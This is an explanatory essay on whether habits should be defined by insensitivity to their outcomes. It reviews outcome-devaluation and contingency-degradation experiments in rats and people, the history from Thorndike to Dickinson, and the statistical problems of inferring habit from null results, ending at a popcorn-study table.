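# Should habits be defined by insensitivity to their outcomes?

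## What does it mean for behaviour to be insensitive to its outcome?

In psychology and neuroscience, a habit is a learned behaviour that a person or animal has repeated so often that familiar surroundings are enough to trigger it. Most researchers would accept this description, but they disagree about what makes such a behaviour a habit. In the study of learning, the usual answer since the 1980s has been outcome insensitivity, which means that the behaviour continues at the same rate after its outcome loses its value or after the behaviour stops producing that outcome. Critics want a definition based on a property that habits have rather than one they lack.

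In their 2022 review, *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues give the example of a driver who sets out at the weekend to visit a friend and drives to work instead. Reaching the office is worth nothing to her that day, so they conclude that something other than the wish for the outcome must be producing the behaviour. That may be right, but perhaps she forgot for a few minutes that it was Saturday and drove to the office on purpose, believing she had to work. Nobody watching the car could tell the difference, which is why the debate about habits has mostly relied on laboratory experiments.

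### Two associations behind one lever press

Instrumental learning is learning from the consequences of one's own behaviour. In the standard case, a hungry rat in a small chamber presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more over the following sessions.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes two associations that could cause the pressing. A response-outcome (R-O) association links the press to the particular pellet it produces. A stimulus-response (S-R) association links the press to the situation, such as the chamber or a tone, and does not represent the pellet. The pellet still matters during S-R learning because, on the traditional view, each reward strengthens the link. Once the link is strong, the situation alone evokes the press.

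A goal-directed action is one that an animal performs because it expects the action to produce an outcome it currently wants. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) sets out two conditions for this. The first is that the animal knows that the action produces the outcome. A rat that hates the pellets but doesn't know that pressing the lever produces them fails this condition. The second is that the animal is able to judge the outcome by its present needs and use that judgement in deciding whether to act. A rat fails this one if it knows what the lever does but can't take its lack of hunger into account when deciding whether to press.

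According to the dual-system framework, two processes control learned behaviour, a goal-directed one based on response-outcome (R-O) associations and a habitual one based on stimulus-response (S-R) associations. Both kinds of association may form during the same training, and a hungry rat pressing a lever for food it likes will look the same whichever process is at work. To distinguish them, researchers change what the rat wants and see whether its pressing changes too.

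### The devaluation experiment, step by step

Outcome devaluation is the procedure for testing whether behaviour is insensitive to its outcome. The learning researchers Adams and Dickinson first developed it for rats. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, ran a complete modern version on 20 rats.

The rats first trained in a chamber with two levers, where a two-minute signal of sound and light indicated which lever would currently deliver sucrose pellets. After an unpredictable wait, which averaged 15 seconds at first and 30 seconds later on, the next press on the correct lever earned a pellet. This irregular schedule is useful because an animal that has earned a pellet for every press soon gives up when the pellets stop, and the experimenters need it to keep pressing long enough for them to count the presses.

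Then they devalued the pellets. On three days they put each rat in an empty cage, away from the levers, with 15 grams of the same pellets and half an hour to eat them. Immediately afterwards they injected half the rats with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half with ordinary salt solution. By the third session the lithium group was eating far fewer pellets. The levers had to be absent so that pressing was never paired with sickness. Bouton describes a stricter control, in which the comparison rats get the same pellets and the same lithium but on separate days, so that a general effect of having been ill can't explain any difference.

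The main test is an extinction test, in which the levers are returned but pressing them delivers no pellets. Turner and Balleine found that the rats that had learned to avoid the pellets pressed at about the same rate as the other group.

Why withhold the pellets? Suppose the experimenters had let them drop. A rat presses out of pure S-R habit, gets a pellet that it now finds disgusting, and starts pressing less because of what has just happened to it. Within minutes it would look like a goal-directed rat. In extinction that route is closed. The only way for the pellet's new badness to affect the pressing is for the rat to combine two things it learned on separate occasions, that the lever produces this pellet and that this pellet is now nasty. (The driver gets no such protection from new information. She arrives at a locked office and finds out.)

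When the pellets are withheld, the rats can also learn that pressing no longer produces them, and so press less. In the mouse experiments of *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior*, this decline dominated what the researchers measured during devaluation tests. Researchers can therefore learn little from the fall in pressing alone, and have to compare animals for which the outcome is devalued with animals for which it isn't.

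If the lithium group presses as much as the controls, the lithium may have failed to put the rats off the pellets. Turner and Balleine therefore ran a rewarded test, which used the same signals and levers but delivered pellets again. This time the lithium group pressed significantly less than the controls and ate fewer of the pellets it earned. The lithium had therefore created an aversion, and the rats could act on it once they encountered the pellets in the chamber. Some laboratories run both tests in one session. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, the rats had five minutes without rewards, then 25 minutes with them.

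### Satiety, instruction and the trouble with weak devaluation

Besides using illness, experimenters can reduce an outcome's value by letting the animal eat its fill just before the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the researchers gave each mouse 45 minutes with the flavour of liquid food it had been earning, and on another day 45 minutes with a different flavour, and counted its unrewarded presses after each. Because satiety wears off, each mouse could serve as its own comparison, which is harder to arrange with a taste aversion. To check the effect of satiety, experimenters usually offer the food again and measure how much the animals eat, as the researchers did with two kinds of pellet in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*.

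A third method, possible with people, is to tell them that the outcome has changed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained students to press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount of real money. The students then read an on-screen message about a crisis, after which one of the two (gold, for instance) would reduce their earnings. They rated how pleasant they found each outcome, then pressed the keys again with no outcomes shown. De Wit and colleagues used a more direct method in an experiment where participants had learned to press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist. The experimenters disconnected the electrodes from one wrist and told the participants they had done so.

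Vázquez-Millán and colleagues ran their study because they suspected that earlier ones had not checked carefully enough whether devaluation had worked. Those studies fed people a snack until they were full and found that many kept pressing for it. But a full person may want the snack for later, or may think that collecting more counts as doing well in the experiment. Pressing for either reason is goal-directed, but the test would still classify it as a habit. When the team used money instead of snacks, most of the 107 students they analysed adjusted their responses. Those who didn't tended to have misread the devaluation message or rated the two outcomes as if it had never appeared. This is a correlation, and some of the analyses behind it were exploratory, but it is still a good reason to check devaluation for each person, since a large average drop in liking can hide several people whose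 liking never dropped.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how researchers read the results. Four groups of rats all press about 20 times a minute at the end of training, which was short for two groups and long for the other two. One group in each pair then acquires an aversion to the pellets.

| Presses per minute (invented) | Extinction test, pellet still valued | Extinction test, pellet devalued | Rewarded test, pellet still valued | Rewarded test, pellet devalued |
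|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 12 | 5 | 19 | 3 |
| Long training | 12 | 12 | 19 | 3 |

After short training, devaluation cuts pressing in the extinction test from 12 presses a minute to 5, and researchers would call that pressing goal-directed. After long training, the devalued group presses as much as its control group, and researchers would call that pressing habitual. The long-trained rats also slow down, from 20 presses a minute to 12, but both groups slow equally, so the cause is the lack of pellets in the test rather than devaluation. "The same rate" in the definition of outcome insensitivity therefore has to mean the same rate as the control group's.

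The rewarded columns show whether the devaluation worked. If the long-trained devalued rats had pressed 19 times a minute there, we would conclude that they still liked the pellets, and the matching rates of 12 would not be evidence of habit. Even with a good check, calling behaviour "habitual" depends on finding no difference between two groups, which is an awkward basis for a conclusion.

### Changing what the action does

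The second part of outcome insensitivity concerns behaviour that has stopped producing its outcome. Contingency degradation tests for this by keeping the outcome just as attractive but changing the schedule so that it no longer depends on the behaviour. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the typical animal version, in which a rat starts to receive the same food whether it presses or not. A goal-directed rat slows down because pressing now gains it nothing.

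There is a simple measure of how much an action matters. Take the probability of the outcome given the action, and subtract the probability of the outcome without it:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, trained people on a task in which responding in a given second was rewarded with probability 0.6 and not responding was never rewarded, so ΔP was 0.6. Raising the probability of a reward without a response to 0.6 would have brought ΔP to zero, which is degradation in the strict sense. They raised it to 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3, so every response now lowered the chance of a reward.

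Insensitivity to contingency degradation formally counts as much as insensitivity to devaluation as a mark of habit, yet Watson and colleagues observe that most habit research relies on devaluation. They don't say why, but one likely reason is that degradation lacks the main advantage of the extinction test. The outcomes have to continue while the learner discovers that its behaviour no longer affects them, so the test itself involves new learning. A rat that keeps pressing might have a habit, or it might be slow to notice the change. Molinero and colleagues asked their participants after each block whether responding produced or prevented the reward. The average answer moved in the right direction, but individuals differed widely in what they had noticed.

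The two procedures can also give different results. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes a change of contingency as a test of the animal's belief about what its action does, and devaluation as a test of its desire for the result. In that study, rats given MK-801, a drug that interferes with memory, still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed impaired in responding to a change in contingency. Molinero and colleagues cite rat studies in which brain lesions had the same selective effect. *The status of human goal-directed actions after manipulations of the action-outcome contingency*, a 2025 preprint by Perez, Merlo and colleagues, reports a related result in people. Participants first learned which action earned which outcome. The researchers then either stopped the outcomes or delivered them regardless of what people did. When they afterwards devalued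 one outcome, people still cut back on the action that used to earn it, and the cut was not significantly smaller than without the change of contingency. Participants had kept their knowledge of what the action once produced, despite the change.

So "insensitive to its outcome" covers two properties, and a behaviour can have one without the other. Anyone who wants to define habits this way has to decide whether a habit needs both.

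### A test for habits, or what habits are

Outcome insensitivity could be evidence that a behaviour is a habit, or it could be what makes the behaviour a habit. If it is only evidence, it is like litmus paper turning red in acid. Chemists don't define acids by this reaction. They have a separate account of what acids are, which explains why the test works and when it will mislead.

Researchers treat insensitivity to outcome both as evidence of habit and as its definition, sometimes within a page. Watson and colleagues treat it as evidence when they explain the dual-system view, in which habits are behaviours driven by stimulus-response (S-R) associations that experimenters infer by ruling out goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues use it as a definition when they describe a rat that keeps pressing for devalued food and write that "thus we define the behavior as a *habit*". Turner and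 Balleine remark that the behavioural differences have become defining features as well as the usual means of identifying which kind of control is at work.

It matters whether insensitivity is a test for habit or the definition of habit. A rat that never learned what the lever produces won't change its pressing when the outcome is devalued. That result is a false positive if insensitivity is a test, but if insensitivity is the definition, the rat does have a habit. A test can also miss a habit. Watson, Gladwin and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task*, describe a driver who means to go to her new office but turns left at the crossroads towards the old one. Suppose instead that she feels the pull to the left and catches herself in time. It seems natural to say that she has a habit and overrode it, but that only makes sense if a habit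 is something more than insensitive behaviour.

The cruder option still has an advantage: researchers can count lever presses to see whether pressing dropped, but they can't observe S-R associations directly. In *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, De Houwer (2019) traces many of the field's difficulties to causal claims in its definitions. If a behaviour is a habit only when no representation of a goal helped to cause it, researchers must establish what caused a lever press before they can classify it.

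Each rival definition replaces insensitivity with a positive criterion. One defines a habit as a response that a cue triggers because repetition has linked the two. Another defines it as automatic behaviour, where "automatic" covers features such as being fast, efficient, unintended, hard to control and outside awareness. The last defines it as an action chunk, a sequence of actions that the animal or person selects and performs as a single unit.

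## Why was outcome insensitivity made the mark of habit?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists disagreed about whether a rat that presses a lever for food knows that pressing brings food. The devaluation test gave them a way to find out, which is why outcome insensitivity became the mark of habit.

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that animals could learn an action without knowing what it leads to. He shut hungry cats in boxes that opened with a latch or a loop, and timed their escapes. A cat would scramble about until it happened on the right movement, then get out and eat, and over many trials it escaped sooner. Thorndike explained this by his law of effect, which Blaisdell (2008) describes as the first general theory of instrumental learning. When an action has a satisfying result, the connection between the situation and the action grows stronger. On this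 account, the cat acquires an urge to push the latch in that box without learning that pushing it leads to food.

Clark Hull later built a mathematical theory on the same basis, in which food strengthens an S-R link by reducing a need such as hunger. His rival Edward Tolman held that animals learn what leads to what, and that a rat in a maze turns left because it expects food on the left and wants it.

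Watching rats learn could not show whether Hull or Tolman was right, because both theories predict that a rewarded rat will press the lever more. Both can also explain why a hungry rat presses harder than a full one, since Hull could say that hunger energises whatever habits the rat has, and Tolman that a hungry rat wants the food more. If the food stops coming, the rat eventually gives up, either because something has weakened or suppressed the link between stimulus and response or because the rat no longer expects food. The predictions differ only when the food loses its value away from the lever. The rat should then press less if Tolman is right, and just as much as before if Hull is.

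### The experiments of 1981 and 1982

In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free, whether or not they pressed. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the control rats an aversion to the free food. In an extinction test, where pressing no longer produced food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

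The free food let the experimenters give every rat an aversion to something it had eaten during the experiment, so neither illness nor a general wariness of food could explain why one group pressed less. One group might still have acquired a stronger aversion than the other, so Adams and Dickinson later let the rats learn to press again, and found that the two aversions were about equally strong.

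The two experiments differed in when the rats got the free food. In one, the earned and free foods came on separate days. The rats might therefore have associated the earned food with lever-pressing days in general, so that spoiling it made those days less exciting. In the other experiment, the two foods alternated strictly within each session, which makes that explanation much less plausible. The rats still pressed less when the food they disliked was the one they had earned. They seem to have learned which food pressing produced, as Tolman would have expected.

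So the founding experiment of modern habit research found goal-directed action. Evidence of habits came a year later, when Adams published further experiments in which he varied the amount of training. Some rats earned 100 food rewards by pressing before he devalued the food, and others earned 500. The rats that had earned 100 pressed less after the devaluation, as in 1981, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their controls.

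This made it possible to think that Thorndike and Tolman had each described part of what rats do. Rats early in training pressed the lever because of what they expected to get, while rats given several hundred more rewards pressed it as Thorndike's theory predicted. Bouton remarks that S-R learning can no longer serve as a complete theory of instrumental behaviour, because it cannot explain the devaluation effect, but that it remains a way to think about how habits form. Once psychologists confined the S-R link to habits, they needed a way to tell when it was in control, and Adams's results with overtrained rats suggested using insensitivity to the outcome.

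### Behavioural autonomy

In his 1985 paper *Actions and Habits*, Dickinson called the overtrained rats' condition behavioural autonomy, meaning that the behaviour has become independent of the current value of its goal. The term describes what an experimenter can observe, but Dickinson also had a theory of how autonomy develops, in which repetition itself was not the cause.

His proposal, which Bouton calls the rate correlational view, was that an animal remains goal-directed as long as it experiences a connection between how fast it responds and how often it is rewarded. On a ratio schedule, the number of presses determines the number of rewards. If each press has a one-in-ten chance of producing a pellet, a rat that presses 20 times a minute earns about 2 pellets a minute, and one that presses 40 times earns about 4. On an interval schedule like Turner and Balleine's, with an average wait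 of 30 seconds before a press can earn a pellet, a rat pressing at those same two rates earns about 1.8 and 1.9 pellets a minute, a difference it would hardly notice.

On this view, the interval schedule should produce habits sooner, and Watson and colleagues report that it does. The theory also explains why overtraining might produce habits. A novice rat presses at an uneven rate, so it sees what happens to the food when it slows down or speeds up. An experienced rat presses and earns food at steady rates, so it has little variation from which to learn that the two are connected. But Bouton adds that researchers have done surprisingly few experiments on whether this loss of correlation eventually turns a practised action into a habit.

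### Belief and desire

The devaluation test also mattered to a more philosophical dispute about when we are entitled to explain an animal's behaviour by what it thinks and wants. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson argued that an action deserves such an explanation only if experiments show that it rests on a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a theoretical paper on goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. They are similar to De Wit and colleagues' two conditions for goal-directed action, which concern what the rat knows about the lever and whether it can act on its present needs.

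Experiments are needed because explanations by belief and desire come so easily that the hard part is finding conditions under which we should give them up. A rat that runs to a food bowl looks as if it wants food and believes the food is there, but *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995), a reply to two critics, points out that people are also tempted to describe sunflowers turning towards the sun in this way.

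Heyes and Dickinson illustrate the point with a pigeon. The bird has learned that a small visual signal predicts food, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenters then introduce an omission schedule, in which any peck cancels the food. As the bird keeps pecking, the signal stops predicting food and the pecking dies away. Food then follows the signal again, and the bird soon resumes pecking. They show one pigeon going through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and say that the cycle can often continue indefinitely.

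Their critics, Allen and Bekoff, had suggested that an animal in this situation might still believe that its approach produces food, because it gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the food comes on exactly the trials when the animal does not peck, and that this food starts the pecking again. If the pigeon were acting on a belief about what pecking does, it should learn from those trials to stop. I find this convincing about the pigeon, and it shows why an experimenter might trust what an animal does after a change more than how purposeful it looked before.

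Heyes and Dickinson acknowledged that a test of this kind can mislead. Suppose that a hungry rat has learned to work for sugar solution, and a researcher makes it thirsty instead. Thirst should change how much the rat wants the drink, so if its behaviour stays the same, the researcher may wrongly conclude that desire has nothing to do with it. Dickinson and a colleague, Dawson, had found that a shift from hunger to thirst changes what rats do only if they have already tried the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they haven't learned what sugar solution is worth to a thirsty animal. Heyes and Dickinson therefore claimed that their criteria were useful in practice, but did not claim that a single failed test could prove anything.

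### The case for the criterion

One argument for defining habits by outcome insensitivity is that it can be tested without self-report. Rats cannot explain why they do things, and people's explanations may be wrong. The devaluation test needs only a behaviour, an outcome and some way of making the outcome less attractive, so researchers can use the same definition for a rat pressing a lever, a mouse with its head held still and a student pressing keys for money. A shared definition helps a great deal when researchers want to learn about habits in people by studying rats.

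The criterion also provides a threshold for habit. Watson and colleagues compare it with the measures that other fields use. Health psychologists ask people how automatic a behaviour feels, and researchers on skill measure how fast people perform it. Both measures come in degrees, and many of these approaches don't specify when a deliberate action has become a habit, such as how automatic flossing must feel before it counts. When the outcome is devalued, the behaviour either drops or it doesn't. Watson and colleagues suspect that real behaviour often mixes habitual and goal-directed responses, so a rat's total presses for a session may fall between the two patterns. That makes the session hard to classify, but each press could still be either habitual or goal-directed.

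The best reason for taking the criterion seriously as a definition is probably theoretical. An S-R link contains nothing about the outcome, so the theory requires insensitivity in the extinction test. Speed is less closely tied to the theory, since an animal might carry out a goal-directed action just as quickly. The criterion has also helped researchers find brain lesions in rats that make pressing more habitual or more goal-directed.

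Finally, the criterion concerns something people have reason to care about, which is whether someone's behaviour will follow their wishes. Imagine a man who salts his dinner before tasting it. His doctor persuades him that he should eat less salt, and he sincerely wants to. If he had been salting his food on purpose, for the taste he expected, his change of mind should be enough to stop him. If he reaches for the salt anyway, more persuasion is unlikely to help, and his family would do better to move the salt cellar.

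The same question comes up in psychiatry. De Wit and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and healthy volunteers learned to avoid shocks. After three training trials with each warning signal, the two groups performed alike. After another 30, the patients responded more often than the volunteers to avoid a shock that could no longer reach them. De Wit and colleagues now think that results like this may reflect weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits. Even if they are right, the finding that patients kept responding after the danger was gone is still useful.

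### When more training does not make a habit

Adams's overtraining result does not replicate reliably. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* refers to a lengthy series of replications, but there are many exceptions. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021) found that rats' goal-directed control seemed to grow with training. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* still responded less for alcohol after drinking it beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions. Bouton's laboratory trained rats to press during a 30-second tone, and they were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewards, although other procedures can produce habits in about 360 rewards. Those rats had earned food in only about half the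 tones, and habits did develop when the researchers arranged for food in every tone. The effect has been even harder to reproduce in people. De Wit and colleagues ran five experiments, including two attempts to repeat the only published success, and failed to produce habits by extended training in any of them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues count two further teams that could not repeat it, and their own study with money found no effect of training for three days instead of one.

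None of this refutes the definition, because a definition can be good even if the thing it defines is rare or hard to produce. But it does weaken one of the reasons for choosing that definition. Adams's results suggested that insensitivity develops with repetition, as habits in the ordinary sense do, but sometimes it doesn't. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi and colleagues, 2017) found that rats were sensitive to devaluation after eight days of training but insensitive after two days and again after sixteen. It would be strange to say that the rats had a habit on the second day, lost it by the eighth and later regained it. A defender can fairly reply that Dickinson never made repetition the cause, and that Garr's rats worked on ratio schedules, where the link between effort and reward is easy to notice. However, this reply moves the definition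 further from what most people mean by a habit. It implies that someone who has brushed her teeth every night for forty years has no habit of doing so if she would stop on learning that it did no good.

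## Can the absence of an effect show that a behaviour is a habit?

Researchers call a rat's lever pressing habitual when they test for an effect of devaluation and find none. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, object that this means asserting the null hypothesis, the assumption in a statistical test that two groups do not really differ. An experiment can give good reason to reject that assumption, but failing to reject it does not show that it is true. Finding no effect is some evidence that there is none, but how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the experiment was to detect an effect if there was one.

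An experimenter may find no effect of devaluation because she tested too few animals, or because the animals were confused, still liked the food, or were working for something else.

### How much ten rats can show

Suppose that devaluation slows rats from 12 presses a minute to 8, and that the standard deviation within each group, a measure of how much individual rats differ, is 5 presses. The true effect is then 4/5, or 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call large. An experimenter compares ten devalued rats with ten controls, using a two-sided t test at the 5% level. The difference between two groups of this size varies by chance, with a standard error of

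5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.24 presses a minute.

The observed difference must be at least 2.10 standard errors, or about 4.7 presses a minute, to count as significant. The true difference is only 4, so she will usually detect it only if the difference in her samples is larger than the true one, and the chance of a significant result is about 39%. In roughly six experiments out of ten she will find no significant difference, and if she follows the usual rule, she will report a habit in rats that have cut their pressing by a third.

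Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that the rats had a habit, with no effect of devaluation, or that they were goal-directed, with an effect of 0.8. She would get a nonsignificant result 95% of the time if they had a habit and about 60% of the time if they were goal-directed. A nonsignificant result would therefore raise the probability of a habit from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. With 26 rats in each group, she would detect the effect about 80% of the time if it existed, so a nonsignificant result would raise the probability of a habit to about 83%.

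In their review, Watson and colleagues say that animal studies often have too few subjects to support the conclusions researchers draw from them. They also say that the length of the test matters. Rats whose pellets have been devalued tend to differ most from controls in the first minutes, before both groups give up because no pellets are coming. Counting presses over a long session dilutes this difference with many minutes in which neither group does much, so a researcher could mistake a goal-directed action for a habit. Watson and colleagues would like researchers to publish the curves for both groups over time, so that readers can see when the groups differed.

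Equivalence tests are a more direct remedy. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then rules out anything larger if the 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely within those limits. With ten rats in each group, the interval extends about 3.9 presses a minute either side of the observed difference. If her limits are 2 presses a minute either side of zero, she cannot pass the test even if the two groups have identical averages. With limits of 4 presses, she needs about 28 rats in each group for an 80% chance of passing when devaluation truly has no effect.

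A Bayes factor measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose one hypothesis is that devaluation has no effect and the other is that it reduces pressing by 4 presses a minute. If the devalued and control groups, with ten rats each, press at the same rate, the Bayes factor favours no effect by about 5 to 1. If the devalued rats press 2 times a minute less than the controls, the data fit both hypotheses about equally well, and the experimenter has learned almost nothing about which is right. Both results would be nonsignificant in a t test. The Bayes factor depends on the effect size the experimenter chose for the second hypothesis, and it is harder to find evidence against a small effect than against a large one.

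If she claims that training produced the habit, she doesn't have to rely on the absence of an effect. She can instead show that devaluation affected long-trained rats less than short-trained ones, which is a difference she can detect. She has to compare the two effects directly, because chance alone often produces a significant effect in one group and not in the other. This comparison takes more animals. If the true effect is 0.8 standard deviations after short training and zero after long training, four groups of ten rats give her less than one chance in four of finding the difference.

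### Confusion, forgetting and exploration

A rat can also fail the devaluation test for reasons other than habit, and testing more rats would not solve this problem. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may press as if from habit when its goal-directed control is working badly, because it is confused or forgetful or has trouble combining its beliefs with its desires. Watson and colleagues add that an animal may fail because it hasn't yet learned what its action does, or because it notices that the pellets have stopped and starts trying out its options. Iguchi's rats were insensitive to devaluation after two days of training and sensitive after eight, perhaps because they hadn't learned enough by the second day.

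The rewarded test helps with some of this, since it can show that the rats dislike the pellets and are able to stop pressing. But a rat that has forgotten which food the lever produces would still press in the extinction test, where no pellets drop to remind it. In the rewarded test, it would see a pellet, remember, and stop. A rat with a habit would produce the same two results, so the rewarded test cannot distinguish between them.

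Experimenters can ask people which outcomes they have learned to expect. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had participants match each picture on the screen to its outcome, and excluded 16 of 123 who showed no sign of having learned the pairings. Researchers who study rats and mice need a less direct method. In an experiment by Gremel and Costa, described by Watson and colleagues, mice learned to press the same kind of lever for the same pellets on two schedules, and their pressing was goal-directed or habitual depending on the context. A poor memory or a general inability to use what it knows would presumably affect a mouse in both contexts, so neither would probably explain the difference.

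Balleine and his colleagues found that damage to certain brain regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, made rats' actions less sensitive to their outcomes, and they took this to mean that the rats had fallen back on habit. Balleine and Dezfouli now think the damage may instead have made the rats worse at retrieving what they had learned or at acting on it. They give more weight to the opposite result, in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum leaves even extensively trained actions goal-directed. If extensively trained rats normally keep pressing because they have forgotten what the lever does, it is hard to see why this damage would restore their memory.

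### Outcomes that keep their value

Comparing short with long training may not rule out the possibility that devaluation was too weak. Devaluation worked on Adams's briefly trained rats, but it may still have been too weak for his overtrained ones. The learning researchers Colwill and Rescorla suggested that long training may make devaluation itself less effective. A rat that has earned 500 pellets has also eaten hundreds of them without harm, and may be harder to put off them.

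*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* gives some support to the idea that experience with the food matters. Hungry rats learned to press for pellets, and the researchers then let some of them eat pellets when they weren't hungry, so that the rats could learn what the food was worth to them in that state. After extended training, this experience no longer affected how much the rats pressed in extinction, which looks like a habit forming. A second experiment traced the change to the rats' greater experience of eating the pellets while hungry, rather than to their extra practice at pressing. The evidence is not entirely clear, because in a final experiment the treatment did affect extensively trained rats.

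Experimenters can test Colwill and Rescorla's suggestion by running consumption checks on both groups. If long-trained rats refuse the pellets as firmly as short-trained rats, a weaker aversion is not a good explanation for their continued pressing.

Devaluation is often weaker in studies with people. Schwabe and Wolf found that stressed people kept responding for food after eating their fill of it, and many researchers took this as evidence that stress promotes habits. Buabang (2023) repeated the study using a bad taste instead of fullness, and the stressed participants adjusted their responses. Buabang leaves open whether the original behaviour was a habit that appears only under certain conditions or was never a habit. When participants have to consume the outcome also matters. Eder (2016), in *Cue-elicited food seeking is eliminated with aversive outcomes following outcome devaluation*,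 studied how a signal for a particular drink prompts people to choose the response that earns it. The signal stopped doing this once the drink tasted bad and participants had to swallow it straight away, but it still worked when they didn't have to drink it immediately.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues addressed such a dispute over two of the earlier snack studies, led by Pool and Gera. On average, participants in those studies pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, but Pool's team found that about two-thirds of individuals had hardly changed. The two teams proposed that the task created habits so effectively that one day of training was enough, whereas Vázquez-Millán and colleagues attributed the results to weak devaluation.

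Of the 107 students who worked for diamonds and gold bars, 55 trained for two blocks on one day and 52 for twelve blocks over three days. Each student's score was the drop in pressing for the devalued outcome minus the drop for the other outcome, so zero meant that devaluation had made no difference. A statistical sorting procedure then divided the students into 71 who had adjusted a great deal and 36 who had adjusted less. Most of the 36 still scored above zero, and their average was similar to that of the "sensitive" participants in the earlier studies. Some of the 36 had not pressed for the devalued outcome at all during the test, but their scores were still low because they had pressed so little during training that there was little room for a drop.

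The less sensitive students made up 24 of the 55 with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days. If they were showing habits, then habits became rarer with practice. Across all participants, the correlation between how well devaluation had worked, judging by their ratings of the two outcomes, and how much behaviour changed was 0.32, and a reanalysis of the data from Pool's and Gera's teams found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. (Changes in hunger did not predict behaviour in either dataset, so being full mattered less than no longer liking the snack.)

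This is good evidence that deficient devaluation produces some apparent habits, but correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. The study also had no comparison group that ate to fullness, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using money. Its finding that the amount of training made no difference to sensitivity is itself a null result, and the Bayesian analysis favoured the model without such a difference by a factor of only 1.62, which is weak evidence.

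A weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, but making the outcome costly can give people enough reason to suppress a habit that they do have. Someone who believes that each press will lose her money has a strong reason to watch what she is doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues acknowledge that participants responding at their own pace could have overridden any habits they had formed.

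### The wrong goal

Even a strong devaluation will have no effect on behaviour if it targets an outcome the person wasn't pursuing. In *Kicking the habit*, De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues (2018) propose that a test for habits is valid only if it is sensitive enough and targets the outcomes that might control the behaviour. They adapted these conditions from research on learning without awareness. A psychologist who claims that people learned something unconsciously has to question them carefully enough to detect any awareness of it, and has to ask about what they learned rather than something related.

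They applied the second condition to a computer task called the fabulous fruit game. A picture of one fruit signals which key to press, and the correct key produces a picture of another fruit and some points. For example, when bananas appear, pressing the right-hand key might earn a coconut. After training, the experimenters announce that certain fruits are no longer worth points. If players keep pressing for those fruits, the experimenters count this as a sign of habit.

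However, a player can do well in training without noticing the coconut. She only needs to know that the right-hand key earns points when she sees bananas. When she later hears that coconuts are worthless, she doesn't connect this with the bananas and keeps pressing for the points she expects. In three experiments modelled on the original studies, De Houwer and colleagues tested for other outcomes and consistently found that participants knew about ones that could have been controlling their behaviour. Changing the value of the points changed how participants responded, even where changing the value of the fruits had not.

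Watson and colleagues, whose group has used this kind of task extensively, accept that the fruits may not have served as goals during training. This affects clinical research, since people who seem more prone to habits on the task may just have paid less attention to the pictures of fruit. Watson and colleagues designed a replacement in which players collect ice creams carried by vans and scooters. Before each block of training, players learn that two of the four ice creams will earn points and two will lose them, so they have to know which vehicle carries which ice cream. In the test, some ice creams change value, and players have 600 milliseconds to decide whether to press.

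The researchers also use the new task to test for a difference instead of relying on the absence of an effect. They compare vehicles whose ice cream has just become worthless with vehicles whose ice cream was always worthless. The correct response to both is to do nothing, but players have been trained to press only for the newly worthless ones. Players did worse with these in both experiments, which a general failure to follow the rules would not explain. However, a player in a hurry might still act on an outdated belief about the ice cream's value, and that response would have a goal. More training did not make players less flexible in either experiment.

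### Stale popcorn

The same objection applies to the best-known apparent demonstration of a habit outside the laboratory. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), Neal, Wood and colleagues gave popcorn to 98 people about to watch film trailers in a campus cinema and 60 people about to watch music videos in a meeting room. The popcorn was either an hour old or seven days old. After 15 minutes the researchers collected and weighed the boxes. They then asked people how much they had liked the popcorn and, as a measure of habit strength, how often they usually ate it at the cinema.

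| Habit of eating popcorn at the cinema | Stale popcorn eaten in the cinema, compared with fresh | Stale popcorn eaten in the meeting room, compared with fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 percentage points less | 11 points less |
| Moderate | 20 points less | 17 points less |
| Strong | 10 points less (not significant) | 23 points less |

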